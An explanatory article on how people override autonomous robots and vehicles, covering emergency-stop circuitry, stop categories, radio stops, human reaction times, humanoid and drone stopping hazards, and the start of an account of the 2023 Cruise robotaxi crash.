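# Human override of autonomous robots in real operating conditions

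## What does overriding a robot involve?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses its own movements and carries them out in the physical world. Examples include factory arms, delivery robots, humanoids and driverless cars. They all go wrong sometimes, and the usual reassurance is that a person will step in. An override is any human act that stops a robot, takes control of it or changes what it is about to do. European Union law requires an emergency stop on most types of machinery, and driverless-car companies employ staff to help stuck vehicles. Whether people can intervene in time depends on the kind of override and on a chain of events that is longer than it may appear.

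### Stopping, taking over and guiding

Stopping a robot takes less skill than any other override. A person presses an emergency stop, a control that halts the machine's dangerous motion. Designers make the button conspicuous and simple so that a panicked operator or a bystander unfamiliar with the machine can use it. Many robots also have protective stops, which the machine's own safety sensors trigger. These are not overrides, because no person triggers them, but they account for many of the stops that people attribute to the emergency button.

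Taking over means that a person replaces the machine as the controller. The clearest case is the safety driver, who sits in an automated vehicle to monitor it and takes over by grabbing the wheel or pressing the brake. An operator on site can take over a mobile robot with a joystick. Taking over is harder than stopping the machine because the person then has to control its movement.

When a person guides a robot, the robot still controls its own motion. The person supplies only an answer, a permission or a new route.

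Remote workers can either guide an autonomous vehicle or take over driving it. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the standards body SAE International, defines remote driving as real-time control of steering, braking and speed by a distant person, and remote assistance as information or advice for a vehicle that continues to perform the whole driving task. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the taxonomy, gave the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. A worker in the operations centre could steer the car round using a joystick and the car's cameras, which is remote driving, or send an instruction and let the car make the manoeuvre, which is remote assistance. Only under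 remote assistance would the car still use its own perception, which might prevent a collision if the worker misjudged the gap.

A police officer in the road has less control over the car than any of these people. If an officer announces over a loudspeaker that a stop sign should be ignored, SAE International does not class this as remote driving. The officer has merely created a condition for the vehicle to sense, so the order works only if the software detects it, interprets it correctly and treats it as binding.

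### The human as supervisor

Most overrides happen within supervisory control, in which a person monitors a machine that acts by itself and intervenes when needed. The idea came out of remote handling. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* traces this history from around 1945 at Argonne National Laboratory, where operators stood outside a sealed "hot cell" and handled radioactive material through mechanical linkages that copied their movements. Electric and hydraulic drives and closed-circuit television soon let operators work from any distance.

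Controlling robots from a distance introduced delay. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how much trouble people have steering a manipulator through a time lag, and the lunar craft Surveyor showed the same problem on a real mission. An operator who sees pictures late ends up moving a little, waiting to see the result, and moving again. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan described a solution in which the operator sends goals instead of movements and a computer at the far end connects sensing to action. According to Sheridan, this helped even where there was no delay, because a machine sometimes had to react faster than a distant human could to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object.

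The term "supervisory control" comes from the workplace. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the human to a boss who gives general directives, which staff turn into detailed actions and report back on in summary. They describe a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene, and learn for next time. Intervening means breaking into the automatic control loop to switch tasks, handle an emergency by hand or do repairs. In their simplest example, a lift operator sees a passenger about to enter and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing.

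Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes an early supervised manipulator designed so that the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine handled the well-defined ones. Engineers made people supervisors partly because they were too slow for the inner control loop, yet an emergency override requires the supervisor to re-enter that loop at the worst moment. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in the system at once.

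For road vehicles, SAE's six levels of driving automation set out who should intervene:

- At Level 0 the person drives. At Levels 1 and 2 the system helps with steering, speed or both, but the person is still the driver, watches constantly and must step in with or without warning.
- At Level 3 the system drives, and a person in reserve must respond to a takeover request, the machine's signal that a person must take control.
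- At Levels 4 and 5 the design expects nobody to intervene. If the vehicle cannot continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable state, usually a stop, and may mean halting in the lane or first pulling out of traffic. Level 4 holds only under set conditions, such as within a mapped district, and Level 5 wherever a human could drive. Waymo's cars are the example of Level 4 that Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, uses.

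Having one of these roles is not evidence that a person is performing it. In SAE International's scheme, for example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

### From hazard to standstill

Total override time runs from the start of a hazard until the human's intervention has made the robot safe. To stop a robot, a person has to complete every step in the following sequence.

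1. The hazard arises. The clock starts here, whether or not anyone is looking.
2. Somebody notices. In the experiment behind *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on plain signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was making no progress. Experts gave the robot longer and stepped in when they saw inefficiency or failure. The task was exploration, where the typical trouble was a robot stuck near a wall. A robot moving smoothly towards someone's hand gives no such sign.
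3. The person understands what is wrong. This takes situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening around the machine and what will happen next.
4. The person decides to act. Reluctance matters here. An emergency stop can mean a costly interruption and a slow restart, so people tend to avoid it and let the process run, as *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) points out. The paper's remedy is a control that interrupts the machine and can also set it going again at once.
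5. The person operates a control, which has to be within reach.
6. The signal arrives. For a remote worker this step includes latency, the delay before a signal sent over a communication link gets there. *LAVQA* (2025) sets out the difficulty: the worker picks a command from the scene at time t, but the command takes effect at t + τ, when the scene has changed. The worker has to judge how the other traffic will move in the meantime, with no instrument for estimating the chance of a collision.
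7. Motion ends.

A takeover request can spare the person from having to spot the hazard. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) ranks human intervention among the most reliable responses when a robot should no longer run unsupervised, and says the hard part is knowing when that point has come. Researchers have tried triggers such as the model's uncertainty or a situation unlike anything in its training. Neither helps when the robot is confidently wrong, because it then sends no request.

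An override fails if any one step fails, however well the others work, for example if the radio link is dead or the operator is looking the other way. Moderate weaknesses across several steps can do almost as much damage. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, show that robot tasks in which every stage must succeed can have a poor overall success rate even when each stage has a high one. The same arithmetic applies to an override, which has six steps after the hazard. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time given that the previous one did, the override works about 74 per cent of the time.

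Good design can reduce the number of steps in an override. One of SAE International's examples is a parking feature that moves the car only while the driver, standing outside, holds down a button on the key fob. If a dog runs into the path, the driver lets go and the car stops. The driver doesn't have to find a control, and the car would also stop if the driver collapsed.

### How far the robot travels in the meantime

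The cost of a slow override is easiest to see as distance. A robot moving at speed v covers vT before braking begins, where T is the time from the start of the hazard to the start of braking. It then slows at a steady rate a. That takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/2a. The total is

d = vT + v²/2a

Total override time is T + v/a, where T covers every step from noticing through the arrival of the signal, v is the robot's speed, and a is its braking rate. The values of T below are assumptions chosen to show the scale, and so are the braking rates of 3 m/s² for a mobile robot at a brisk walking pace and 7 m/s² for a car at about 48 km/h.

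| Case | v (m/s) | T (s) | Before braking (m) | While braking (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, person watching with a hand on the stop | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.38 | about 0.8 |
| Robot, person has to look up and reach | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.65 | 0.38 | about 2.0 |
| Car, person has to take in the scene first | 13.4 | 2.7 | 36 | 13 | about 49 |

Better brakes would hardly help in the slower of the two robot cases, because the robot covers more than four fifths of its stopping distance before the brakes take effect. The car similarly travels about 36 m before it begins to slow.

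Solving the formula for T gives the longest T that still avoids a collision. If someone stands 1 m in front of the robot, braking takes 0.375 m, and the robot covers the remaining 0.625 m in about 0.42 s at 1.5 m/s, so T can be no longer than that. If the person is closer than 0.375 m, no override can stop the robot in time, however quickly a human triggers it. The formula assumes that the robot holds its speed until the brakes engage and that stopping is safe. An arm that is still accelerating will travel further, and a two-legged robot that loses power may fall.

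### Speed, authority and reliability

Whether anyone can count on an override comes down to three tests.

An override is fast enough if it takes effect before the harm does, so the speed required varies greatly with the hazard. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) holds that people respond too slowly for many contact, balance and collision events, and leaves those to automatic protection on the robot itself. It reserves for people the ambiguous or high-consequence decisions that allow enough time. On that view, a remote worker who needs half a minute to intervene may be fast enough for a driverless car waiting at a blocked junction, but too slow to stop a robot arm closing on someone's wrist.

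Authority is whether the machine must yield to this person immediately. Under SAE International's definitions, a system at Levels 1 to 3 disengages as soon as the driver, or the user on standby to drive, requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, the most automated, the system may delay. A delay can be justified because a passenger who has been asleep is poorly prepared to take over a car at motorway speed. The rules for taking control can also differ from those for handing it back. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes a model in which a human can take control without the machine's agreement but must coordinate with the machine to hand it back.

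Reliability is how often the override works when one is needed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that an override button gives little protection to an operator who lacks information, training, physical access or time, and it calls for testing takeovers under realistic workloads and communication conditions. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* includes attention in its takeover threshold. The advantage that human control must offer before a person takes over is proportional to 1/p, where p is the person's propensity to override, so someone half as likely to step in does so only when the advantage is twice as large.

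Gao and colleagues ask that any intervention rate be reported with its denominator. For overrides, the right denominator includes hazards that nobody noticed. Reliability is therefore hard to measure, because those hazards are the least likely to appear in an operator's log.

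## How fast and reliable is an emergency stop?

Pressing the emergency stop on a small factory robot can bring the arm to rest within about half a second. The button and its wiring are the strongest parts of the system, because engineers have spent decades removing ways for them to fail. The radio links that replace the wire on mobile robots are weaker, and so is the person pressing the button, who may well take longer to react than the machine takes to stop.

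### From the button to the brakes

A typical emergency-stop button has a red mushroom-shaped head that latches when someone pushes it in. Two sets of contacts sit behind the head, each on its own circuit, and current flows through both while the robot is free to run. Pressing the button opens both circuits. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so it has the same effect as a press.

The two circuits lead to a safety relay, a device that cuts the machine off when either circuit opens. Early machines relied on an ordinary relay, in which a coil pulls metal contacts together. After many cycles those contacts can weld shut, and then pressing the stop button does not stop the robot. A safety relay contains two relays, either of which can break the output on its own. A mechanical link joins the contacts within each relay, so a welded contact holds the others in a position that a monitoring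 circuit can detect, and the machine will not start again until someone has fixed the fault. This check matters as much as having two relays, because without it the first weld would go unnoticed and the robot might run for months with only one working relay.

The safety relay then removes the motors' power. It can open contactors, which are heavy switches between the motors and the supply, or it can send the motor drives a "safe torque off" signal, which stops them from supplying the energy that produces torque. A motor without torque coasts, and an arm holding a heavy part may sag, so the joints also need brakes. Usually springs press the brakes on and an electric current holds them off, so they grip whenever the power is lost.

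ABB's *Stopping distance / time* (2021) gives test results for the IRB 1200, a small factory arm, at full speed, fully extended and with its heaviest load. When ABB cut the power immediately, single joints stopped in 0.21 to 0.34 seconds. In the version with a reach of 0.7 m, the base joint still turned 36° before it stopped, which moves the tip of the arm about 0.44 m. ABB moved only one joint at a time, so a movement that combines several joints could carry the tool further.

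### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power:

- **Category 0** removes power immediately. The brakes do all the work.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the motors bring the robot to a controlled halt, and removes it once the robot stands still.
- **Category 2** is also a controlled halt, but the power stays on afterwards.

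On the IRB 1200, a category 0 stop was the quickest. A category 1 stop took 0.34 to 0.43 seconds, and the base joint of the 0.7 m arm turned through 75° instead of 36°, moving the tip about 0.92 m, roughly twice as far as under category 0. But a category 1 stop keeps the arm on its programmed path. Under category 0, each joint brakes as hard as it can and the arm can leave that path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains, so it might hit a fixture or person it was steering round. An immediate power cut is worse still for some machines, such as a walking two-legged robot, which would fall over.

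According to *Emergency stop considerations*, a guide from the motor manufacturer JVL, the standard allows a category 0 or category 1 emergency stop, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 does not qualify because it leaves the motors powered, so a control fault could set the robot moving again.

Manufacturers have used this freedom differently. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) lists the stops available on three arms. On the UR10e, a Universal Robots arm sold for work beside people, the emergency stop is a category 1 stop that keeps the arm on its path. The arm uses category 0 only for internal faults and breaches of its safety limits. On the KUKA iiwa, the strictest stop the experimenters could trigger was category 0. Someone who knows how one arm behaves after a stop therefore can't assume that another will behave the same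 way.

### What the button must do

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, specifies how an emergency stop must behave on any machine. A single human action must be enough to trigger it. It must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with protective functions such as releasing a trapped person or suppressing a fire. The stop must last until someone deliberately resets it by hand, which allows the machine to be restarted but must not itself restart it.

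ISO also requires emergency stops to be designed so that nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing one. The designer must therefore make sure that the stop creates no new hazard.

Each button normally has to stop the whole machine. ISO allows exceptions, for example where stopping a whole line of linked machines would be dangerous, but each button must then be clearly marked to show what it stops. Otherwise, a person who runs to the nearest button might stop the conveyor and leave the robot moving.

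ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for safeguarding. It is meant to add to fences and protective stops, which provide most of the protection.

A protective stop is triggered by a sensor, such as a light curtain across the entrance to a robot's cell or a scanner on the floor. *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes an ABB controller with separate safety inputs for such sensors. A stop through any of these inputs can be category 0 or category 1, just like one from the emergency button. The two kinds of stop differ more in how the robot restarts. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a category 2 protective stop in which the motors keep their power while the robot stands still and sensors monitor the area. Once everyone has left, the robot may resume without anyone pressing a button. This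 saves time and reduces wear on the contactors somewhat, and a factory can tolerate many such stops a day. ISO 13850 would forbid such an automatic restart after an emergency stop.

Stopping performance can also change after installation, and OSHA tells employers to periodically check both it and the safety distances that depend on it. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the latest edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, includes a mandatory method for measuring stopping time and distance.

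### The switch that stops when a hand panics

Fences and light curtains do little to protect a worker who has to be inside the cell with a live robot, for instance to teach it a new movement. The worker carries a hand-held controller called a teach pendant. According to OSHA, the robot may then move no faster than 250 mm per second, and only while the worker holds an enabling switch on the pendant in its middle position. The robot stops if the worker lets go of the switch or squeezes it past the middle.

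The third position exists because frightened people may grip a switch harder instead of releasing it. *Operation of enabling switches* cites tests, described in a note in the American robot safety standard, in which people facing an emergency would sometimes release an object and sometimes "hold on tighter". A simple dead-man switch, with only "held" and "released" positions, would not stop the robot if the operator gripped harder.

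DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide from the German accident insurers, adds a requirement for the release of a fully squeezed enabling switch. As the hand relaxes, the switch passes back through its middle position, where it must not enable motion again. The switch also must not start a movement by itself, so the worker needs a second control for that.

This override is faster than an emergency button because the worker's hand is already on the control. It still depends on the worker reacting, and one who hasn't noticed the arm coming will keep holding the switch in its middle position.

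### How much room a stop needs

Since no stop is instantaneous, the sensor that triggers it must stand some way from the danger. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning protective devices, gives the minimum distance as

S = KT + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from detection until the dangerous motion ends, and C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor before the sensor responds.

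*Safe physical HRI* (2019), a study of human-robot interaction, gives figures for a real arm. It uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, 0.1 seconds for the robot to react to the stop signal, and another 0.43 seconds for the arm to halt. KT is therefore 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.43), or about 0.85 m, and C is added to that. For people and robots that share a space, the study uses a fuller formula that also accounts for the robot's own travel and for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. Each extra tenth of a second before the arm halts adds 16 cm for the person's movement alone.

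T contains no human reaction time, because the formula assumes that a sensor triggers the stop.

### Stopping a robot by radio

An emergency stop button on the wall or on the robot itself is of little use when the robot is driving away. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* notes that, with warehouse and factory vehicles, the button may be out of reach or the moving robot too dangerous to approach. A hand-held transmitter is the natural alternative, but a radio link lacks a wire's most useful property, which is that a break stops the robot. A transmitter that sent a signal only in an emergency would be silent both when all was well and when its battery was flat.

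Designers therefore have the transmitter send "safe to run" many times a second, rather than "stop" only in an emergency. Each message restarts a timer on the robot. If the messages cease, the timer runs out and cuts the power, so the robot stops if the transmitter's battery dies, the signal is blocked, or the robot moves out of range.

*Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually well-documented example from the Technical University of Darmstadt. Athena is a 50 kg tracked rescue robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s. Its remote stop costs less than €90 and uses three radio links at once. Bluetooth Low Energy and a protocol called ESP-Now transmit the button's state 20 times a second, and LoRa, a slower backup, transmits it about nine times a second. The remote sends any change in the button's state immediately. If nothing arrives on any link for 300 milliseconds, the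 robot cuts power to its motors. Buttons on the robot's arm are also wired to shut off the motors, even if the microcontroller has failed.

To test the remote stop, Fabian and colleagues switched its state 1,000 times in each of five conditions and timed the response.

| Condition | Mean delay (ms) | Spread (± ms) | Longest delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of sight, 12 m | 8 | 3 | 29 |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 | 5 | 113 |
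| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 | 4 | 62 |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 | 29 | 128 |
| LoRa only, line of sight, 12 m | 249 | 4 | 268 |

The average delays were excellent, but the longest delays varied between conditions. Behind the pillar, the typical delay was as short as in the open, but the longest was almost four times the longest in line of sight, presumably because a few messages were lost and a later repeat got through. The stop worked in every trial, though a thousand trials per condition are too few to rule out rare failures. All the tests took place within 12 m. Fabian and colleagues put the range at about 20 m with obstacles and more than 70 m without, which is less than commercial systems offer.

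For these figures, Fabian and colleagues timed how quickly power returned after the button was released, not how quickly it was cut. They did so because leftover voltage takes a while to drain through the measuring circuit after a cut, and because the 300 ms timer could have switched the power off even if the stop message never arrived. A message takes the same time whether it cuts or restores power, so the test fairly measures the radio link, but it doesn't measure how long a moving robot takes to stop. At top speed, Athena travels about 5 cm in 33 ms, 37 cm in 249 ms and 45 cm in the full 300 ms, all before its tracks begin to slow.

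The last of those distances is due to the timer. A shorter cut-off would reduce it, but every radio link loses messages, and a short timer would stop the robot over ordinary losses. Suppose that a single link sends 20 messages a second and loses one in ten at random. With a cut-off of 100 ms, two losses in a row would stop the robot, which would happen about 650 times an hour. With 300 ms, it would take six losses in a row, which would happen about once in 15 hours. Tripling the cut-off therefore makes needless stops roughly ten thousand times rarer, but adds 30 cm of travel at Athena's top speed.

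Real message losses tend to cluster because interference comes in bursts. If another transmitter swamps the band for half a second, all the messages in that time are lost, and a 300 ms cut-off is no better than a 100 ms one. Adding links helps only if they don't fail together. Athena's two fast links both use the 2.4 GHz band, as does much Wi-Fi traffic, so a crowded band could block both and leave the robot with only LoRa, whose delay is about 30 times as long in line of sight. Fabian and colleagues varied the obstacles and, in one condition, the links, but not the amount of other radio traffic. That would be the obvious next test, since OSHA lists radio-frequency interference among the causes of control faults in industrial robots, though it notes that current designs tolerate it better.

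Late messages can also delay the stop. A "safe to run" message sent over LoRa just before someone presses the button arrives about a quarter of a second later. If it restarts the receiver's timer and no later message gets through, the worst case grows from 0.3 to about 0.55 seconds. The receiver needs to recognise and discard old messages.

A needless stop matters less if it is easy to recover from, which is one argument for having two levels of stop. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a mobile robot with both. Its wireless stop cuts power to the wheeled base, so that a person can push the robot out of the way, but leaves the arms powered and holding their position. A button on the robot disconnects the battery and shuts down everything, including the sensors and the control computer. The wireless stop is gentler on the robot and quicker to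 undo, but arms that hold still under power resemble a category 2 stop, which would not count as an emergency stop under the factory standards.

Distance also makes restarting a robot risky, because someone who stopped it from across a warehouse may not see a colleague kneeling behind it. For this reason, a remote stop sold by IDEC, a maker of safety equipment, requires a manual reset of the machine afterwards, Automation World reports.

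### Machine delay and human delay

In the 1980s several researchers measured how fast people respond when a robot arm does something unexpected. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) divides the response into noticing, deciding and moving the hand. Nine men watched an arm travel back and forth to a fixed point and hit a button when it went past that point, which it did on three of every 20 to 30 passes. At 15 cm/s the men took about 400 ms to respond, and the arm overran by 6 cm. At 45 cm/s they took 250 ms, probably because a faster movement is easier to see, but the arm overran farther, by 10.9 cm.

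These times are close to the best achievable, because the men knew what kind of fault to expect, had practised, and had nothing else to do. Helander and colleagues also report an earlier Japanese experiment, by Sugimoto and others, in which the fault was more surprising. People pressed a button that should have made the robot rise, but it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop. Adding two standard deviations, a common allowance for slower responses, gives 1.42 seconds.

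The slow responses matter most for safety, and they cast doubt on the speed limit for teaching a robot. Someone programming an arm may have their face 20 to 30 cm from it. In 1.42 seconds, the arm travels about 20 cm at 14 cm/s, the limit the Japanese industry body recommended, and over 35 cm at 25 cm/s. Helander and colleagues called the 25 cm/s limit "clearly arbitrary", and OSHA gives the same limit today (250 mm per second). In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) tested nine people and found that the arm overran further when they had a demanding task, the light was very dim, or the movement began at the edge of their vision. Beauchamp recommended 17 cm/s for work near robots without dead-man switches. Modern pendants have enabling switches, so the worker doesn't have to reach for a button, and the old figures probably overstate the danger for someone holding a pendant.

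Reaching can take a good share of the total. Helander and colleagues estimate it with Fitts' law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

time = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

Here D is the distance to the button, S is the button's size, and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 ms. For a 4 cm button half a metre away, the formula gives 0.26 to 0.44 seconds. The reach is much shorter when the hand is already on the pendant. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) timed twelve men from when their fingers left a touch pad until they hit the stop button. A one-inch button on the front of the pendant took as little as 0.110 seconds, and a half-inch button on the side took as much as 0.169. This difference of about 60 ms, due only to the button's position and size, is greater than the average delay that a stone wall added to Athena's radio signal.

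The decision to stop is harder to quantify. Helander and colleagues treat it as a trade-off between stopping a robot that was behaving safely and failing to stop one that wasn't. Where management pressures workers to keep the line moving, Helander and colleagues expect workers to demand stronger evidence of danger before pressing the button and so to miss more real emergencies, which a better button would not prevent.

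A working radio link adds little to these times. Fabian and colleagues judge its normal delay to be within the margin of error of human reaction time, though they accept that the worst delay could double it. The arm's stopping time is of the same order as an alert person's reaction time, so relying on a person roughly doubles the total stopping time at best and can easily quadruple it.

If a colleague with a button, rather than a light curtain, had to stop the arm in *Safe physical HRI* when someone walked towards it, the colleague's reaction time would have to be added to T in the separation formula. With Sugimoto's average reaction time, KT, the distance the person walks before the arm stops, grows from 0.85 m to 1.7 m. With the slower reaction time, it grows to about 3.1 m. Both longer distances assume that the colleague is watching the robot with a hand close to the button.

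## When does stopping cause harm?

An emergency stop makes sense only if the machine is safer once it has stopped. This is nearly always true of a fixed arm with an empty gripper. But machines that need power to stay upright or in the air are not safer once stopped, and a car may not be if it stops in the wrong place, so stopping them can cause a second accident.

### Why a humanoid falls

A standing humanoid constantly makes small corrections at its ankles, knees and hips to stay balanced. If the motors lose power, the corrections stop and the legs fold. Even if the knees stayed locked, the robot would tip over about its ankles. With its centre of mass 0.7 m above the ground, a lean of 1 cm would grow to about 21 cm within a second. A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.7 m releases about 410 joules, the same energy it would have moving at 3.7 m/s.

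Brakes like those on a factory arm would not solve the problem for a walking robot. They would lock its joints, but it would still fall over if stopped in the middle of a step.

Safety engineering for machines assumes that a machine without power is harmless. But a humanoid is safe only while its software, sensors and motors keep it balanced, so stopping it safely depends on the same equipment that may have just failed. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

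A humanoid also can't stop at any moment it likes. In the simplest model of walking, the robot can come to rest only by putting a foot at a spot called the capture point, which lies ahead of its centre of mass by

distance = v√(h/g)

Here v is its forward speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.5 m/s and a height of 0.7 m, the distance is about 13 cm. If the capture point lies beyond the foot on the ground, the robot has to finish its step before it can stand still. Braking harder doesn't help, because stopping too abruptly can knock the robot off balance.

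Ding and colleagues at Siemens measured how long a humanoid robot takes to stop. They put a Unitree G1, a small commercial model, in a 3 by 1.5 m work cell with a light curtain across the open side. The curtain, safety computer and radio link took roughly a tenth of a second, and the robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to reach a balanced standstill. They put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, but including the longest radio delay the system tolerates would bring it to nearly 1.3. The separation formula for light curtains uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. At that speed, a person covers about 2 m in that time, which is more than the width of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them as well.

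They also cut the robot's communications in four different ways, three times each. It came to a balanced stop every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but after only twelve trials, the true failure rate could still be about one in five.

The bigger difficulty is proving that the stop will work. For a conventional emergency stop, Siemens calculates that the pair of contactors that cut the power will fail dangerously about 1.45 times in every billion hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for the software that keeps a humanoid upright.

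### Can it stop from here?

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked how often a humanoid can stop safely. Their G1 humanoid took an object from a conveyor cart, walked to another spot and put it down. Its emergency stop ran a fallback program to bring it to a standing pose with both arms raised beside its body. A moment in the task counted as stoppable if the fallback was likely enough to reach that pose without a fall, a collision or a joint passing its limit.

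Sun and colleagues used a simulator to replay moments spread evenly through the task, and triggered the stop at each one. The stop failed at about 28 per cent of these moments in purely simulated runs, and at 35 per cent when the starting positions came from recordings of the real robot.

In this task, most of these failures were collisions rather than falls. The robot's legs stayed still, but the stop included moving its arms to a final pose, and its upper body hit something on the way because the fallback program had no information about the surroundings. The danger was therefore greatest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and low while it was walking.

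The share of unsafe moments also depended on the floor, rising from 30.5 to 36.8 per cent when the simulated floor had more grip. The robot's feet no longer slid slightly during the halt, and it was more likely to trip over them.

Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise in advance when stopping would be unsafe, so that the robot can stop before it reaches that point. In five new runs on the real robot, the network caught 94 per cent of the unsafe moments but also flagged 30 per cent of the safe ones. They argue that detection above 99 per cent would satisfy SIL 2, a standard reliability grade for safety functions. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the network passed 99 per cent only in simulation, at a setting where it wrongly flagged 38 per cent of the safe moments. Ding, Cui and Wang, who worked on both papers, wrote five months later that such a monitor cannot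 by itself support certification.

### Getting down safely

A humanoid standing under power is not in a very satisfactory safe state. Ding and colleagues tentatively liken their stop to category 1, but while the motors stay on it looks more like category 2, which doesn't qualify as an emergency stop. One solution is a controlled descent, in which the robot finishes its step, lowers itself until it can rest without effort, and only then loses power. The battery, balance sensors and controller must work throughout the descent, and the robot needs enough clear floor to kneel or sit on.

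The American company Agility Robotics makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit. When someone presses the emergency stop on the 2025 version, the motors keep their power until the robot can halt without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility did not consider this feature enough to protect people nearby. In *Built for the Real World*, the company writes that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers.

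Agility designed its successor, Digit 5, to leave them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot watches for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In the company's promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Despite the headline, the kneeling is a protective stop, and it makes mechanical sense because a kneeling robot has less far to fall. But the video cannot show how often the sensors miss someone, or whether the robot can kneel in time while holding a 50-pound load.

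There is still no finished international standard for such a robot. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility itself proposed a new standard. That proposal led to ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced.

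ISO's safety standard for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISS's *Robotics — Part 1*, an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* now lists it as a committee draft under consultation, and it still needs a public enquiry and final approval before publication. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. China may set its own rules. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including electrical and mechanical safety, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026).

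### Loads, trapped people and drones

A stop that cuts power can make a robot drop its load if the gripper needs power to stay closed. Even if the grip holds, Ding and colleagues note that an interruption during handling may leave the workpiece in an unknown state. It could be half inserted in a machine, for instance. Whoever restarts the robot has to find out what state the workpiece is in.

If a robot arm is pressing someone against a wall when it stops, brakes that lock it in place keep the pressure on. To free the person, the arm has to back off, or rescuers need a way to release the brakes and push it by hand.

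A multirotor drone has no passive safe state in the air. If its motors stop at a height of 30 m, it reaches the ground in about 2.5 seconds at roughly 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. It can hover only until its battery runs down, so its safe state is on the ground, clear of people.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Stopping a car can also go wrong, though it should be simpler because a car stays upright without power. In the worst known case, a driverless taxi in San Francisco operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then moved again.

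Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, and published both through an *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two documents. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

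At about 9:29 pm, a woman was crossing an intersection against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there, and its driver fled. Times in the table are in seconds after the robotaxi hit her.

| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m in front of it |
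| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 | Its software reacts to a slipping wheel and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, with a tyre on her leg |

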